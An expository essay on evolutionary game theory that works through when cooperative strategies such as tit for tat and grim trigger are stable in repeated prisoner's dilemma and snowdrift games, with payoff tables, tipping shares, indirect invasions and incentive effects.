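In the snowdrift game S is larger than P, so T > R > S > P. Sigmund describes a version in which two players receive 40 dollars each if somebody pays a fee of 30. If both are willing to pay, they split the fee and make R = 25 each. If only one is willing, that player makes S = 10 and the other makes T = 40. If neither is willing, both get P = 0. The best reply to somebody who refuses to pay is therefore to pay the whole fee.

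This weakens grim trigger's threat. Once grim trigger starts defecting, the other player does best to cooperate in every later round and earn S instead of P. No strategy can punish more harshly, because a player who always cooperates earns at least S in every round. The condition for grim trigger to be a best reply to itself becomes

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δS/(1 − δ),

which gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − S).

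In Sigmund's game this is 15/30 = 1/2. The prisoner's dilemma formula would give 15/40 = 3/8, which is too low.

The threat is also less credible than in the prisoner's dilemma, because if two grim trigger players are both defecting, each would do better by cooperating. A pair can avoid this by agreeing that whoever defects first must cooperate from then on, while the other defects. Each is then playing a best reply to the other, and the first defector still earns only S a round, so the minimum remains 1/2.

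TFT does worse. Since T > R and S > P, T + S is always larger than R + P, so the alternator bound is always TFT's minimum. In Sigmund's game that bound is 15/15 = 1, so TFT is not stable at any δ below 1.

The same happens whenever cooperators split a fixed cost. Doebeli and Hauert (2005), in *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game*, use a benefit b that both players receive and a cost c that cooperators share:

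T = b, R = b − c/2, S = b − c and P = 0.

The pair's combined payoff is 2b − c whether one player does the work or both do, so taking turns yields as much as sharing every job (2R = T + S). The alternator bound is therefore always 1, and TFT is never stable. When c is less than b, grim trigger's minimum is 1/2. When c is between b and 2b, doing the job alone is no longer worthwhile, so the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma and grim trigger's minimum rises to c/(2b).

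Doebeli and Hauert reviewed earlier studies of the repeated snowdrift game and concluded that repetition may generally favour cooperation. Ramazi and Cao gave a more precise answer for a game with a fixed number of rounds and no discounting. Their players use ALLC, ALLD, TFT or suspicious TFT, which defects first and then copies the other player's last move. None of these strategies counts rounds, so no player can defect only in the last round. Against TFT, suspicious TFT makes the same moves as the alternator.

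They proved that under the replicator equation every population settles at a rest point. One stable outcome is always a mixture of ALLC and ALLD, with ALLC's share equal to

(S − P)/(S − P + T − R).

This is also the share of cooperators in the one-round game, so repetition never removes that outcome. Repetition can also add a more cooperative outcome, depending on how R compares with the average of T and S.

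If R is below that average, the other stable outcome is a mixture of TFT and suspicious TFT. Take an eight-round game with T = 6, R = 4, S = 3 and P = 2. Almost every population that starts with all four strategies ends in one of two states:

| Final population | Average points per round | Share of moves that are cooperative |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 ALLC, 2/3 ALLD | 3.33 | 1/3 |
| 5/6 TFT, 1/6 suspicious TFT | 4.08 | 5/6 |

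The second population earns slightly more than the 4 points a round it would earn from full cooperation, because TFT and suspicious TFT players take turns defecting when they meet and average 4.5.

If the number of rounds is even and R is above the average of T and S, a population with enough TFT players at the start can end up fully cooperative, with only TFT and ALLC left. If the number of rounds is odd, R has to be somewhat higher, because suspicious TFT exploits TFT once more than TFT exploits it. With T = 3 and S = 1, R must exceed 2 in a six-round game and about 2.14 in a seven-round game. This difference shrinks as the game gets longer, and the requirement approaches 2R > T + S, which is also the condition for TFT to have a minimum discount factor below 1.

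## Is cooperation above the minimum an attractor of the replicator dynamics?

Cooperation above the minimum is not an attractor. When δ is above 2/3, a small disturbance to a population of TFT players stays small, but selection does not draw the population back. Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, require that no mutant can invade a stable endpoint of evolution and that selection leads back to it after a disturbance. TFT fails the second requirement because it ties with ALLC. Raising δ does not break this tie, but occasional mistakes do, and they can make some cooperative strategies evolutionarily stable.

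The tie matters because ALLC players never retaliate. If enough of them accumulate, defectors can enter a population that would have kept them out before.

### TFT, ALLC and ALLD together

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and δ = 0.9, the three strategies earn these totals.

| | against TFT | against ALLC | against ALLD |
|---|---|---|---|
| **TFT** | 30 | 30 | 9 |
| **ALLC** | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| **ALLD** | 14 | 50 | 10 |

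The possible mixtures of three strategies form a triangle, with a pure population at each corner. Along the edge between TFT and ALLC there are no defectors and everyone earns 30, so every point on that edge is a rest point.

Suppose TFT has a share x of such a population and ALLC has the rest. A few ALLD players who enter earn 14x + 50(1 − x), or 50 − 36x. They earn no more than the others if 50 − 36x ≤ 30, which requires x to be at least 20/36, or about 0.56. In general, ALLD stays out only if

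x ≥ (T − R)/(δ(T − P)).

The required share of retaliators, x, is grim trigger's minimum discount factor divided by δ. Only a share x of a defector's partners retaliate, so xδ must reach the value that δ must reach when everyone retaliates. At δ = 1/2 the required share is exactly 1, so the condition fails if even one player is ALLC. As δ approaches 1 the required share falls towards 1/2, so more than half of the players must be ready to retaliate, however patient they are.

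### Where an invasion by defectors ends

ALLD can enter a population without taking it over, because its advantage comes from exploiting ALLC players, who become scarcer as it spreads. Let x, y and z be the shares of TFT, ALLC and ALLD. TFT's payoff is 9z higher than ALLC's, so the ratio x/y rises as long as any defectors are present.

To find out where the population ends up, consider the quantity

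Q = z − 16x + 2y.

Substituting the payoffs into the replicator equation gives

dQ/dt = Q(30x + 30y + 10z − f̄),

where f̄ is the population's average payoff. Because the rate of change is a multiple of Q itself, Q can never change sign. If Q starts out positive, ALLD takes over. If it starts out negative, ALLD dies out and the population returns to the edge between TFT and ALLC. On that edge z is zero, and Q is negative when x is above 1/9.

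The table shows what happens at δ = 0.9 when a very small number of ALLD players enters a mixture of TFT and ALLC.

| TFT's share at the start | ALLD's highest share | Final population |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | none to speak of | 60% TFT, 40% ALLC |
| 50% | 3% | 62% TFT, 38% ALLC |
| 20% | 79% | 99% TFT, 1% ALLC |
| 10% | 100% | all ALLD |

In the third row, defectors grow to almost four-fifths of the population before they run out of ALLC players to exploit. TFT players, who cooperate with one another, then recover and replace the defectors.

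For other payoffs and discount factors, ALLD takes over completely if TFT's share is below

(1 − δ)(T − R)/(δ(R − P)).

This is the one-off gain from defecting, T − R, divided by the total a defector expects to lose in later rounds. In the example, the gain is 2 and the loss is 18, so the ratio is 1/9.

| δ | ALLD can enter if TFT's share is below | ALLD takes over if TFT's share is below |
|---|---|---|
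| 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.01 |

In a finite population, chance gives some players more offspring or imitators than others, so the shares drift along the edge between TFT and ALLC even when nobody defects. García and Traulsen found that a small simulated population of TFT, ALLC and ALLD players spent much of its time on this edge and left it when drift had produced enough ALLC players for ALLD to spread.

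Failed invasions by defectors, by contrast, raise TFT's share. If 2% of a population that is 70% TFT and 30% ALLC switches to ALLD, the defectors die out, but they reduce the payoffs of ALLC players more than those of TFT players, and TFT ends with about 70.7% of the population. Occasional defectors therefore help to maintain the retaliation that keeps defectors out. When invasions are rare, drift has more time to act between them.

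### Boyd and Lorberbaum's argument

ALLC is an obvious threat to TFT, but more mildly forgiving strategies can also undermine it. In *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987) argued that this kind of problem affects every non-randomising strategy, and that it "casts doubt on several of Axelrod's conclusions" about reciprocity.

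Their case against TFT uses two mutants. Tit for two tats defects only after two defections in a row, and suspicious TFT defects first and then copies the other player. The totals at δ = 0.9 are as follows.

| | against TFT | against tit for two tats | against suspicious TFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| **TFT** | 30.00 | 30.00 | 23.68 |
| **Tit for two tats** | 30.00 | 30.00 | 27.00 |
| **Suspicious TFT** | 26.32 | 32.00 | 10.00 |

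TFT and tit for two tats always cooperate with each other, so they earn the same payoff when they meet. They differ against suspicious TFT, which defects in the first round. TFT retaliates in the second round, suspicious TFT retaliates in the third, and the two take turns defecting for the rest of the game. Tit for two tats doesn't retaliate after a single defection, so both players cooperate from the second round on.

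Both strategies earn S in the first round against suspicious TFT. From the second round on, tit for two tats earns R every time, while TFT earns T, S, T, S and so on. Tit for two tats therefore does better if

R/(1 − δ) > (T + δS)/(1 − δ²),

which simplifies to

δ > (T − R)/(R − S).

This is the alternator bound. When δ is strictly above it, alternating against TFT scores less than cooperating, which deters a mutant that alternates. But TFT falls into the same alternation when it retaliates against suspicious TFT's first defection, so it would score more by ignoring that defection. Tit for two tats does ignore it, and therefore outscores TFT against suspicious TFT at every δ strictly above the bound.

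If recurrent mutation or some other source keeps supplying suspicious TFT players, tit for two tats slowly replaces TFT. It is a poor replacement because, at δ = 0.9, an alternator earns 40.5 points against tit for two tats, while tit for two tats earns 30 against itself.

The argument extends beyond TFT because any strategy must specify moves for histories that never occur when it plays itself. A mutant can differ from the resident strategy in one of those moves and still tie with it. Their payoffs differ only if a third strategy brings about such a history, and when δ is high enough, some third strategy that does this gives the mutant the higher payoff.

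### How both claims can be true

Axelrod and Hamilton called TFT evolutionarily stable, while Boyd and Lorberbaum said no pure strategy was. Jonathan Bendor and Piotr Swistak explained in *Types of Evolutionary Stability and the Problem of Cooperation* (1995) that the claims do not conflict, because they concern different kinds of stability.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Stability Concepts in Evolutionary Games* gives the payoff condition behind each position. The conditions differ only in what they require when a mutant ties with the resident strategy.

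| Condition | If a mutant ties, the resident must … | Does TFT meet it at δ > 2/3? |
|---|---|---|
| Axelrod (collective stability) | do nothing more | yes |
| Bendor and Swistak (neutral stability) | do at least as well against the mutant as the mutant does against itself | yes |
| Maynard Smith (ESS) | do better against the mutant than the mutant does against itself | no |
| Boyd and Lorberbaum | do at least as well as the mutant against every third strategy | no |

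The encyclopedia also lists three ways in which claims about stability can differ: whether the resident strategy eliminates the invaders or merely survives them, whether the invaders are all alike or a mixture, and whether the result holds for the replicator equation alone or for any process that favours more successful strategies.

The last of these makes a large difference in Boyd and Lorberbaum's example, for instance when the population is 98% TFT, 1% tit for two tats and 1% suspicious TFT, and δ = 0.9.

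| Strategy | Average points |
|---|---|
| Tit for two tats | 29.97 |
| TFT | 29.94 |
| Suspicious TFT | 26.21 |
| Whole population | 29.90 |

TFT's share grows under the replicator equation because it does better than average, even though it is not the most successful strategy here. Suspicious TFT dies out, leaving about 1.02% tit for two tats and the rest TFT. If everybody instead copied the strategy with the highest average score, the whole population would switch to tit for two tats in one step, for a gain of 0.03 points.

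TFT is therefore stable under the replicator equation in the sense that it survives small invasions, even by a mixture of strategies. However, the invaders do not always disappear, and the result does not hold for every rule by which strategies might spread.

Bendor and Swistak also found that the kind of stability TFT has is very common. When δ is high enough, strategies with every level of cooperation, from none to complete, can meet the neutral condition, so knowing that a strategy meets it is little help in predicting how a population will behave. The stable strategies differ in how large an invasion each can survive. Bendor and Swistak (1997), in *The Evolutionary Stability of Cooperation*, concluded that part of Axelrod's account was false but that his main intuition was right in one respect. Under a standard evolutionary dynamic, cooperative strategies that retaliate need the smallest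 share of the population to be stable, and strategies of pure defection need the largest. They proved this for a large class of games that also includes the stag hunt and chicken (another name for the snowdrift game).

### Could a family of strategies be the attractor?

TFT alone cannot be an attractor, but TFT and the strategies that tie with it might form one together. A population could then drift within this group while selection eliminated every strategy outside it. This would work only if drift within the group never gave an outside strategy an advantage.

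In *Evolution of Strategies in Repeated Games with Discounting*, Van Veelen studied how that requirement can fail. In an *indirect invasion*, a mutant that earns the same as the resident drifts into the population and gives a second mutant an advantage it would not otherwise have. A strategy that withstands all such sequences is *robust against indirect invasions*. It belongs to a set of strategies that is asymptotically stable as a whole, which is what cooperation would need to be an attractor.

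García and van Veelen (2016), in *In and out of equilibrium I*, proved that no strategy in the repeated prisoner's dilemma has this property when the continuation probability is "large enough". Every equilibrium has a neutral mutant that can make it possible for a second mutant to invade. Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2025), in *Repeated games with partner choice*, note that the result also covers populations in which a finite number of strategies coexist.

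A population leaves cooperation by moving from TFT through ALLC to ALLD. García and van Veelen illustrate this at δ = 3/4. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, ALLD can enter at that δ once ALLC's share exceeds one third, and it takes over once ALLC's share exceeds two thirds.

Graser and colleagues explain why a route of this kind always exists. A cooperative equilibrium depends on the threat of punishment, but nobody punishes while everyone cooperates, so a mutant that never punishes earns the same as everyone else. Any strategy that cooperates with itself has such a mutant, which plays the moves the original strategy makes against itself, whatever the other player does. Once that mutant is common, ALLD can defect against it without being punished. Grim trigger punishes as harshly as possible, but it is just as vulnerable as TFT because it also ties with ALLC.

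### The route out of defection

A population of ALLD players has the opposite weakness. Nobody in it ever starts to cooperate, so a mutant that would reward cooperation, such as Suspicious TFT, earns the same as ALLD. Once Suspicious TFT has drifted in, a player who cooperates first can do well. García and van Veelen's example is a strategy that cooperates twice and then copies the other player's last move.

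| δ = 0.9 | against ALLD | against suspicious TFT | against cooperate twice, then copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ALLD** | 10.0 | 10.0 | 17.6 |
| **Suspicious TFT** | 10.0 | 10.0 | 32.0 |
| **Cooperate twice, then copy** | 8.1 | 27.0 | 30.0 |

The new strategy earns 1.9 points less against ALLD, and 17 more against suspicious TFT, than the 10 points that everyone else earns. It can enter once suspicious TFT makes up about 10% of the population. ALLD then dies out, and the population settles at 17/19 of the new strategy and 2/19 suspicious TFT. Suspicious TFT survives because its opening defection goes unpunished. The average player earns 29.7 points, almost as much as under full cooperation.

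TFT could also take the second step, and at δ = 0.9 it needs only about 7% of the population to play suspicious TFT. It loses only one point against each ALLD player because it stops cooperating after the first round. Suspicious TFT therefore helps both to undermine TFT, by giving the more forgiving strategy an advantage, and to end universal defection.

Cooperation takes more drift to destabilize than defection does. At δ = 0.9, a TFT population becomes vulnerable once 44% of it has drifted to ALLC, and an ALLD population once 7% has drifted to suspicious TFT. Populations do not necessarily escape from defection more often, because the right second mutant also has to appear while the population is vulnerable. ALLD is a simpler rule than TFT, and some ways of generating mutants would produce it more often.

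### How large is "large enough"?

At any δ where a cooperative strategy is stable, cooperation can still break down, because a mutant that never punishes earns the same payoff as that strategy, and ALLD can exploit the mutant.

Graser and colleagues point out that the route out of ALLD does require a minimum δ, because whoever starts to cooperate pays for it at once and collects the reward later. The strategy that cooperates twice earns S + δR/(1 − δ) against suspicious TFT, while suspicious TFT earns P/(1 − δ) against itself. The first is larger if

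δ > (P − S)/(R − S),

which is 1/3 in the example.

Other pairs of mutants can succeed at a lower δ. The most generous neutral mutant would defect until the other player cooperated and then cooperate for ever, even if the other player went back to defecting. A second mutant could cooperate once, at a cost of P − S, and then earn T instead of P in every later round. No reward can be larger than that, so a population of defectors has a route out only if

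δ(T − P)/(1 − δ) > P − S,

or equivalently

δ > (P − S)/(T − S).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is 1/5. Below it, drift among strategies that defect against one another can never make it worthwhile to start cooperating, so universal defection is robust and the theorem fails. Above it, every pure strategy that is a best reply to itself can be displaced after drift, whether or not it cooperates.

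In the example, this covers every δ at which cooperation can be stable, since stable cooperation requires δ ≥ 1/2. When δ is between 1/5 and 1/2, populations can move away from universal defection even though no pure strategy that cooperates with itself is stable.

The theorem shows that these routes exist, but not how often populations take them. The earlier working paper *In and Out of Equilibrium* acknowledges that they could be rare compared with the number of possible strategies. It also reports that the routes generally lead both to more cooperation and to less. In García and van Veelen's simulations, populations did move between cooperation and defection in this way.

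Models with a short list of strategies can easily miss such routes. Leaving out ALLC makes TFT look like an attractor, and leaving out suspicious TFT makes ALLD look like one. *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, which studies a game in which the players move in turn, reports a cooperative equilibrium that remains stable even with mutation in the replicator equation, but attributes this partly to the restricted set of strategies. García and Traulsen criticise the list of TFT, ALLC and ALLD because two of its three strategies are cooperative. They found less cooperation when they included every strategy that responds to the opponent's last move.

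### If retaliation has a cost

TFT and ALLC tie only if being able to retaliate doesn't lower a player's payoff. Unlike ALLC, TFT has to keep track of what the other player did. If that effort lowers TFT's payoff even slightly, ALLC earns slightly more than TFT in a cooperative population, and selection removes TFT even without drift.

Van Veelen and García (2012), in *In and out of equilibrium II*, treat each strategy as a machine with a number of internal states and subtract a small amount from its payoff for each state. ALLC and ALLD need one state each. TFT needs two, one for cooperating and one for defecting, but it never uses the second when it plays itself. A mutant without the unused state earns the same payoffs in the game and has less subtracted. They prove that a neutrally stable strategy must therefore defect in the first round.

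Cooperation is still possible later in the game. One strategy that can sustain it defects for n rounds, then cooperates, and goes back to the beginning if the other player defects. The states it needs for punishment are no longer idle, because it passes through them at the start of every game. A player who defects during the cooperative phase gains T − R and then goes through n rounds of mutual defection, so the strategy is stable, for small enough costs, if

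(δ + δ² + … + δⁿ)(R − P) > T − R.

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, one opening defection is never enough to make cooperation stable. Two are enough if δ is above about 0.62, and three if it is above about 0.54. As the number of opening defections increases, the minimum δ approaches 1/2, the minimum for grim trigger, but the players have to wait longer before they cooperate.

These strategies remain vulnerable to indirect invasion. A mutant with the same number of states can ignore defections during the cooperative phase and incur no larger a complexity penalty than the resident, which again allows ALLD to invade.

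ALLD becomes evolutionarily stable at every δ, however small the cost. Suspicious TFT needs two states to do what ALLD does with one, so it no longer ties with ALLD and selection works against it. But if the cost is tiny, this selection is weak, and in a finite population chance can still make suspicious TFT common enough for cooperation to start. In van Veelen and García's simulations with low costs, populations moved among strategies with different levels of cooperation, even though ALLD was the only evolutionarily stable one.

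## How large a share of cooperators is needed at the start?

A cooperative population can be stable against small disturbances and still collapse after a larger one. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and δ = 0.51, a population of TFT players keeps out a few ALLD players, but defection takes over if ALLD's share passes 7.5%. At δ = 0.9, TFT recovers even when ALLD makes up nine-tenths of the population. The *tipping share*, x*, is the share of TFT players above which cooperation recovers and below which it collapses. Cooperation must also pass this share to spread in a population of defectors.

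### TFT against ALLD

If players can choose only between TFT and ALLD, four expected totals describe the game.

| | against TFT | against ALLD |
|---|---|---|
| **TFT** | R/(1 − δ) | S + δP/(1 − δ) |
| **ALLD** | T + δP/(1 − δ) | P/(1 − δ) |

Against an ALLD player, TFT earns P − S less than ALLD would, because it cooperates in the first round and defects in every later one. Against a TFT player, TFT earns more than ALLD would by

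K = (R − P)δ/(1 − δ) − (T − R).

K is a defector's later losses minus the one-off gain from defecting, so it is positive only if δ is above grim trigger's minimum, (T − R)/(T − P).

If TFT has a share x of the population, its average payoff exceeds ALLD's by

xK − (1 − x)(P − S).

This is zero when x = (P − S)/(P − S + K). Multiplying the top and bottom by 1 − δ gives the tipping share in terms of the payoffs:

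x* = (P − S)(1 − δ)/[(P − S)(1 − δ) + R − T + δ(T − P)].

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this simplifies to

x* = (1 − δ)/(3δ − 1).

Since P − S is 1 in this game, TFT scores one point less against an ALLD player than ALLD would, whatever the value of δ. TFT's gain over ALLD against a TFT player depends on δ.

| δ | TFT's gain against a TFT player (K) | Tipping share x* | Largest share of ALLD that TFT survives |
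|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 1 | none |
| 0.60 | 1 | 1/2 | 50% |
| 0.67 | 2 | 1/3 | 67% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 1/5 | 80% |
| 0.90 | 16 | 1/17 (about 0.06) | 94% |
| 0.99 | 196 | 1/197 (about 0.005) | 99.5% |

At exactly x*, both strategies earn the same, so the population doesn't change. One extra TFT player makes TFT the better strategy, and its share then rises to 100%. One extra ALLD player has the opposite effect. An end point's *basin of attraction* is the set of starting shares that lead to it, so defection's basin runs from 0 to x* and cooperation's from x* to 1.

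These basins do not depend on the replicator equation. Bendor and Swistak (2001), in *The Evolution of Norms*, call a process evolutionary if strategies with higher payoffs grow faster. With two strategies, every such process moves the population away from x* in the same direction as the replicator equation does, though perhaps at a different speed.

Grim trigger earns the same totals as TFT against ALLD and against itself, so it has the same tipping share. However, the formula compares a cooperative strategy only with ALLD. At δ = 0.6, TFT withstands ALLD as long as ALLD players make up less than half the population, but a single alternator still earns more than the TFT players around it.

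### When half is enough

When x* is below one half, TFT is the better choice for a player who considers a partner equally likely to play TFT or ALLD. Economists then say that TFT *risk-dominates* ALLD, which means that cooperation has the larger of the two basins.

TFT risk-dominates ALLD when its gain against a TFT player exceeds its loss against an ALLD player, or K > P − S. Substituting for K gives

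(R − P)δ/(1 − δ) > (T − R) + (P − S).

For grim trigger to be stable, the losses in later rounds have to cover only T − R, the gain from defecting against a cooperator. For risk dominance they must also cover P − S, the cost of cooperating with somebody who turns out to be a defector. Solving for δ gives

δ > 1 − (R − P)/(T − S),

which is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6 in the example. The risk-dominance threshold is higher than grim trigger's minimum in every prisoner's dilemma, because P − S is always positive. TFT's own minimum can be on either side of it.

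| T, R, P, S | Grim trigger's minimum | TFT's minimum | Risk dominance over ALLD | x* at δ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| 4, 3, 1, 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 4, 3, 2, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 5, 4, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.14 |

The first and third games have the same minimum discount factor for grim trigger, but at δ = 0.7 cooperators must initially make up 27% of the population in the first game and 60% in the third. Mutual defection gives each player 2 in the third game, so a cooperator loses more by meeting a defector, and retaliation hurts defectors less.

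A higher sucker's payoff raises TFT's minimum discount factor but lowers the tipping share. Raising S from 0 to 0.5 in the first game halves the payoff TFT loses when it meets a defector. At δ = 0.9, where TFT is stable for both values of S, the tipping share falls from about 5.9% to 3.0%.

One half is a natural benchmark for a player who knows nothing about a partner. *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations* gives a benchmark of x* below one third for a single TFT player to displace ALLD in a finite population subject to chance.

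### Starting from a small cluster

At δ = 0.9, nearly 6% of a population of defectors must switch to TFT before TFT scores higher than defection, so a single mutant cannot start the spread of cooperation. Axelrod and Hamilton proposed that the first few TFT players could overcome this if they live near one another or are related, because they may then meet each other far more often than they would under random pairing.

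Suppose TFT players are a negligible share of the population, but each has a probability p of meeting another TFT player. A TFT player then expects

pR/(1 − δ) + (1 − p)[S + δP/(1 − δ)].

The ALLD players almost never meet anyone from the cluster, so they earn P/(1 − δ). TFT does better if

p > (P − S)(1 − δ)/[R − δP − S(1 − δ)].

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is (1 − δ)/(3 − δ), which is 1/21 at δ = 0.9. The cluster can therefore grow if its members have more than about 4.8% of their interactions with each other.

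This looks like the tipping share of 1/17, and the two are easy to confuse. Take a value of 5% for each at δ = 0.9:

| | TFT players earn | ALLD players earn |
|---|---|---|
| A tiny cluster whose members meet each other 5% of the time | 10.05 | 10.00 |
| A population that is 5% TFT and mixes at random | 10.05 | 10.20 |

TFT players earn the same whether they are clustered or mix at random, because either way they meet another TFT player 5% of the time. Defectors earn more under random mixing, because they too meet TFT players 5% of the time and collect T in the first round. TFT therefore spreads when its players are clustered but dies out when they mix at random. T appears in the formula for x* but not in the condition on p, because the cluster calculation assumes that defectors never exploit anyone.

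The condition on p also has little to do with the minimum discount factor. At δ = 0, the example requires p > 1/3. Each pair of players then meets only once, so TFT never retaliates, but TFT players still earn more than defectors if enough of their meetings are with each other. The calculation assumes that defectors don't meet members of the cluster, which stops being true as the cluster grows. It shows that cooperation can start, but what happens afterwards depends on who then meets whom.

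Clustering does not help defectors in the same way. In a TFT population at δ = 0.9, ALLD earns 14 against a TFT player but only 10 against another ALLD player, so a small cluster of defectors does worse than a lone one. More generally, two players of the same strategy cannot average more than R a round when 2R > T + S, so meeting each other cannot lift a few mutants above a population already earning R. Axelrod concluded that if a single mutant cannot invade a strategy that is never the first to defect, a cluster cannot either, and he compared this asymmetry between cooperators and defectors to a ratchet.

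### Invaders of every kind

The ratchet works only while the invaders are a negligible share of the population. A large group can invade even when a small cluster cannot, because the natives meet its members often and lose points to them. A mixture of ALLC and ALLD is more dangerous to TFT than ALLD alone. At δ = 0.9, TFT needs to make up only 6% of the population to survive an invasion by ALLD alone, but the mixture can spread if TFT's share is below 56%.

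Bendor and Swistak define a strategy's *minimal stabilizing frequency* as the share of the population it needs to withstand an invading group of any composition. In a long game, this share can never be much below one half, as a simple kind of invader shows. These invaders defect in the first round and recognise each other by that defection. If the other player also defected, an invader cooperates from then on. Otherwise it keeps defecting. At δ = 0.9, the totals against TFT are as follows.

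| | against TFT | against an invader |
|---|---|---|
| **TFT** | 30 | 9 |
| **Invader** | 14 | 28 |

The invaders cooperate among themselves almost as well as the TFT players do, and each group treats the other as defectors, so the larger group has the advantage. To do as well as the invaders, TFT needs 54% of the population at δ = 0.9 and 50.4% at δ = 0.99, because the opening defection matters less in a longer game.

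The same argument works against any pure strategy. Let v be the average payoff per round that the native strategy earns against itself. The invaders can recognise each other by opening with whichever move the natives do not open with, at a cost that becomes negligible as δ approaches 1. After that they earn R a round from one another. By defecting against the natives, they earn at least P from each and leave the natives with at most P. So if the natives have a share x, they can keep up only if

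xv + (1 − x)P ≥ xP + (1 − x)R,

which requires

x ≥ (R − P)/[(R − P) + (v − P)].

With R = 3 and P = 1, a strategy that always cooperates with itself (v = 3) must make up at least half the population. A strategy that averages 2 points a round against itself must make up at least two-thirds, and ALLD, which averages 1, must make up the whole population.

Bendor and Swistak proved that some strategies reach the lower bound. As δ approaches 1, the minimal stabilizing frequency approaches one half for every strategy that is never the first to defect and always defects immediately after the other player does, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the theorem. TFT and grim trigger both qualify. Conversely, a strategy can reach this limit only if it cooperates with itself in all but a finite number of rounds. (The encyclopedia says at one point that the frequency "never exceeds 1/2",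 but that describes the size of the invasion a strategy can survive. The share of natives it needs cannot be lower than one half in the limit.)

The theorem gives Axelrod's preference for TFT some support that the earlier stability results did not. Bendor and Swistak describe the cooperative equilibrium as the easiest "to reach and retain".

This conclusion depends on the assumptions that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, the chance of another round is constant, and strategies' shares change according to the replicator equation. The invading group can contain any finite number of strategies, but nobody makes mistakes or chooses moves at random. Errors alter the basins of attraction, and according to the encyclopedia, even a tiny group of more accurate TFT players can displace TFT players who sometimes err.

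This is also weak stability, so small groups of other strategies could enter one after another and remain. Once the original strategy held less than half the population, the next group could displace it. The minimal stabilizing frequency measures resistance to one large shock, so it does not necessarily indicate how long a strategy will last under repeated small ones.

Whether cooperators retaliate immediately also matters. WSLS cooperates with a defector every second round, and according to the encyclopedia's calculations, ALLD overturns it once defectors exceed 10% of the population. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, even a single ALLD player outscores a WSLS population at any δ below 1. ALLD alternately earns 5 and 1 against WSLS, which averages to the 3 that WSLS players earn from each other, but discounting favors ALLD because the 5 comes first.

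### Moving the tipping share

An outside authority could change x* by fining defectors or rewarding cooperators. *The Effect of Punishment and Reward on Cooperation in a Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kangas, 2023) compares *targeted* incentives, which are attached to a particular payoff, with *general* incentives, which apply to everyone who plays a given strategy.

A targeted punishment takes away a fraction θ of the temptation payoff, so a player who exploits a cooperator gets T(1 − θ). TFT's gain against another TFT player rises by θT, and the tipping share becomes

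x* = (P − S)/(P − S + K + θT).

Kangas works through a game with payoffs of 8, 6, 4 and 2 and a one-in-four chance of ending after each round, so δ = 3/4. Without punishment, the share of cooperators needed at the start, x*, is 1/3. Confiscating half the temptation payoff lowers it to 1/5, and confiscating all of it lowers it to 1/7. Confiscating the second half therefore reduces x* by less than confiscating the first, and no fine of this kind, however large, brings x* to zero.

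The fine applies only when a defector exploits a cooperator, so nobody pays it in a population of defectors. The first TFT player to appear still loses P − S to each defector and meets no other TFT players who could make up the loss.

Under a general punishment, every ALLD player pays an amount ν for each game, whoever the partner is. The tipping share is then

x* = (P − S − ν)/(P − S + K),

which reaches zero when ν equals P − S. In Kangas's game this is 2 points, out of the 16 that two defectors each expect from a whole game. With any larger charge, TFT earns more than ALLD even when it is very rare, and universal defection is no longer stable.

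Rewards work the same way. A bonus on R raises K but does not change the payoff of a TFT player who meets only defectors. A flat payment to every TFT player has the same effect on x* as an equal charge on every ALLD player. The table shows the effect of each incentive in the game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 at δ = 0.6.

| Incentive | x* |
|---|---|
| None | 1/2 |
| Fine of 1 point for exploiting a cooperator | 1/3 |
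| Fine of 2 points for exploiting a cooperator | 1/4 |
| Bonus of 1 point a round for mutual cooperation | 2/9 |
| Charge of 0.5 points a game on every ALLD player | 1/4 |
| Charge of 1 point a game on every ALLD player | 0 |

General incentives are more powerful but harder to administer. An authority can fine exploitation after detecting a single act, but it has to know who is following ALLD to charge every player who uses that strategy. This is difficult because a TFT player who is exploited in the first round makes the same moves as a defector from the second round on.

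As Kangas states, the tipping share x* is an unstable point that marks the boundary between two basins. If x* is 1/7, defection disappears from a population with more than 1/7 TFT players, and cooperation disappears from one with fewer. Elsewhere in the paper, Kangas also reads x* as the proportion of defectors who remain, which would mean a population of 86% cooperators and 14% defectors, but nothing in the model holds a population at that mixture. Stronger punishment makes full cooperation easier to reach but does not change the number of defectors left there, which is zero.

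### Does the size of the basin predict what people do?

The minimum discount factor and the tipping share predict different behavior in laboratory experiments. If all that matters is whether cooperation can be an equilibrium, people should start to cooperate once δ passes grim trigger's minimum. If they also worry about meeting a defector, they should cooperate more as x* falls, and cooperation might remain rare until δ is well above that minimum.

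The evidence favours the second prediction. *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* traces the problem with the first to experiments by Roth and Murnighan in 1978, which showed that the equilibrium threshold predicts cooperation poorly. Later researchers turned to risk dominance, and in 2011 Dal Bó and Fréchette proposed using the size of defection's basin of attraction, which is x*, to predict cooperation.

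Breitmoser (2012), in *Cooperation, but no reciprocity*, credits Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo with identifying a discount factor threshold above which experimental subjects cooperate predictably, and describes it as "substantially above" the minimum for grim trigger. Their threshold is the one for risk dominance. A later version of the paper (Breitmoser, 2013) connects it to the existence of an equilibrium that survives small changes in the players' payoffs, which not every Nash equilibrium does.

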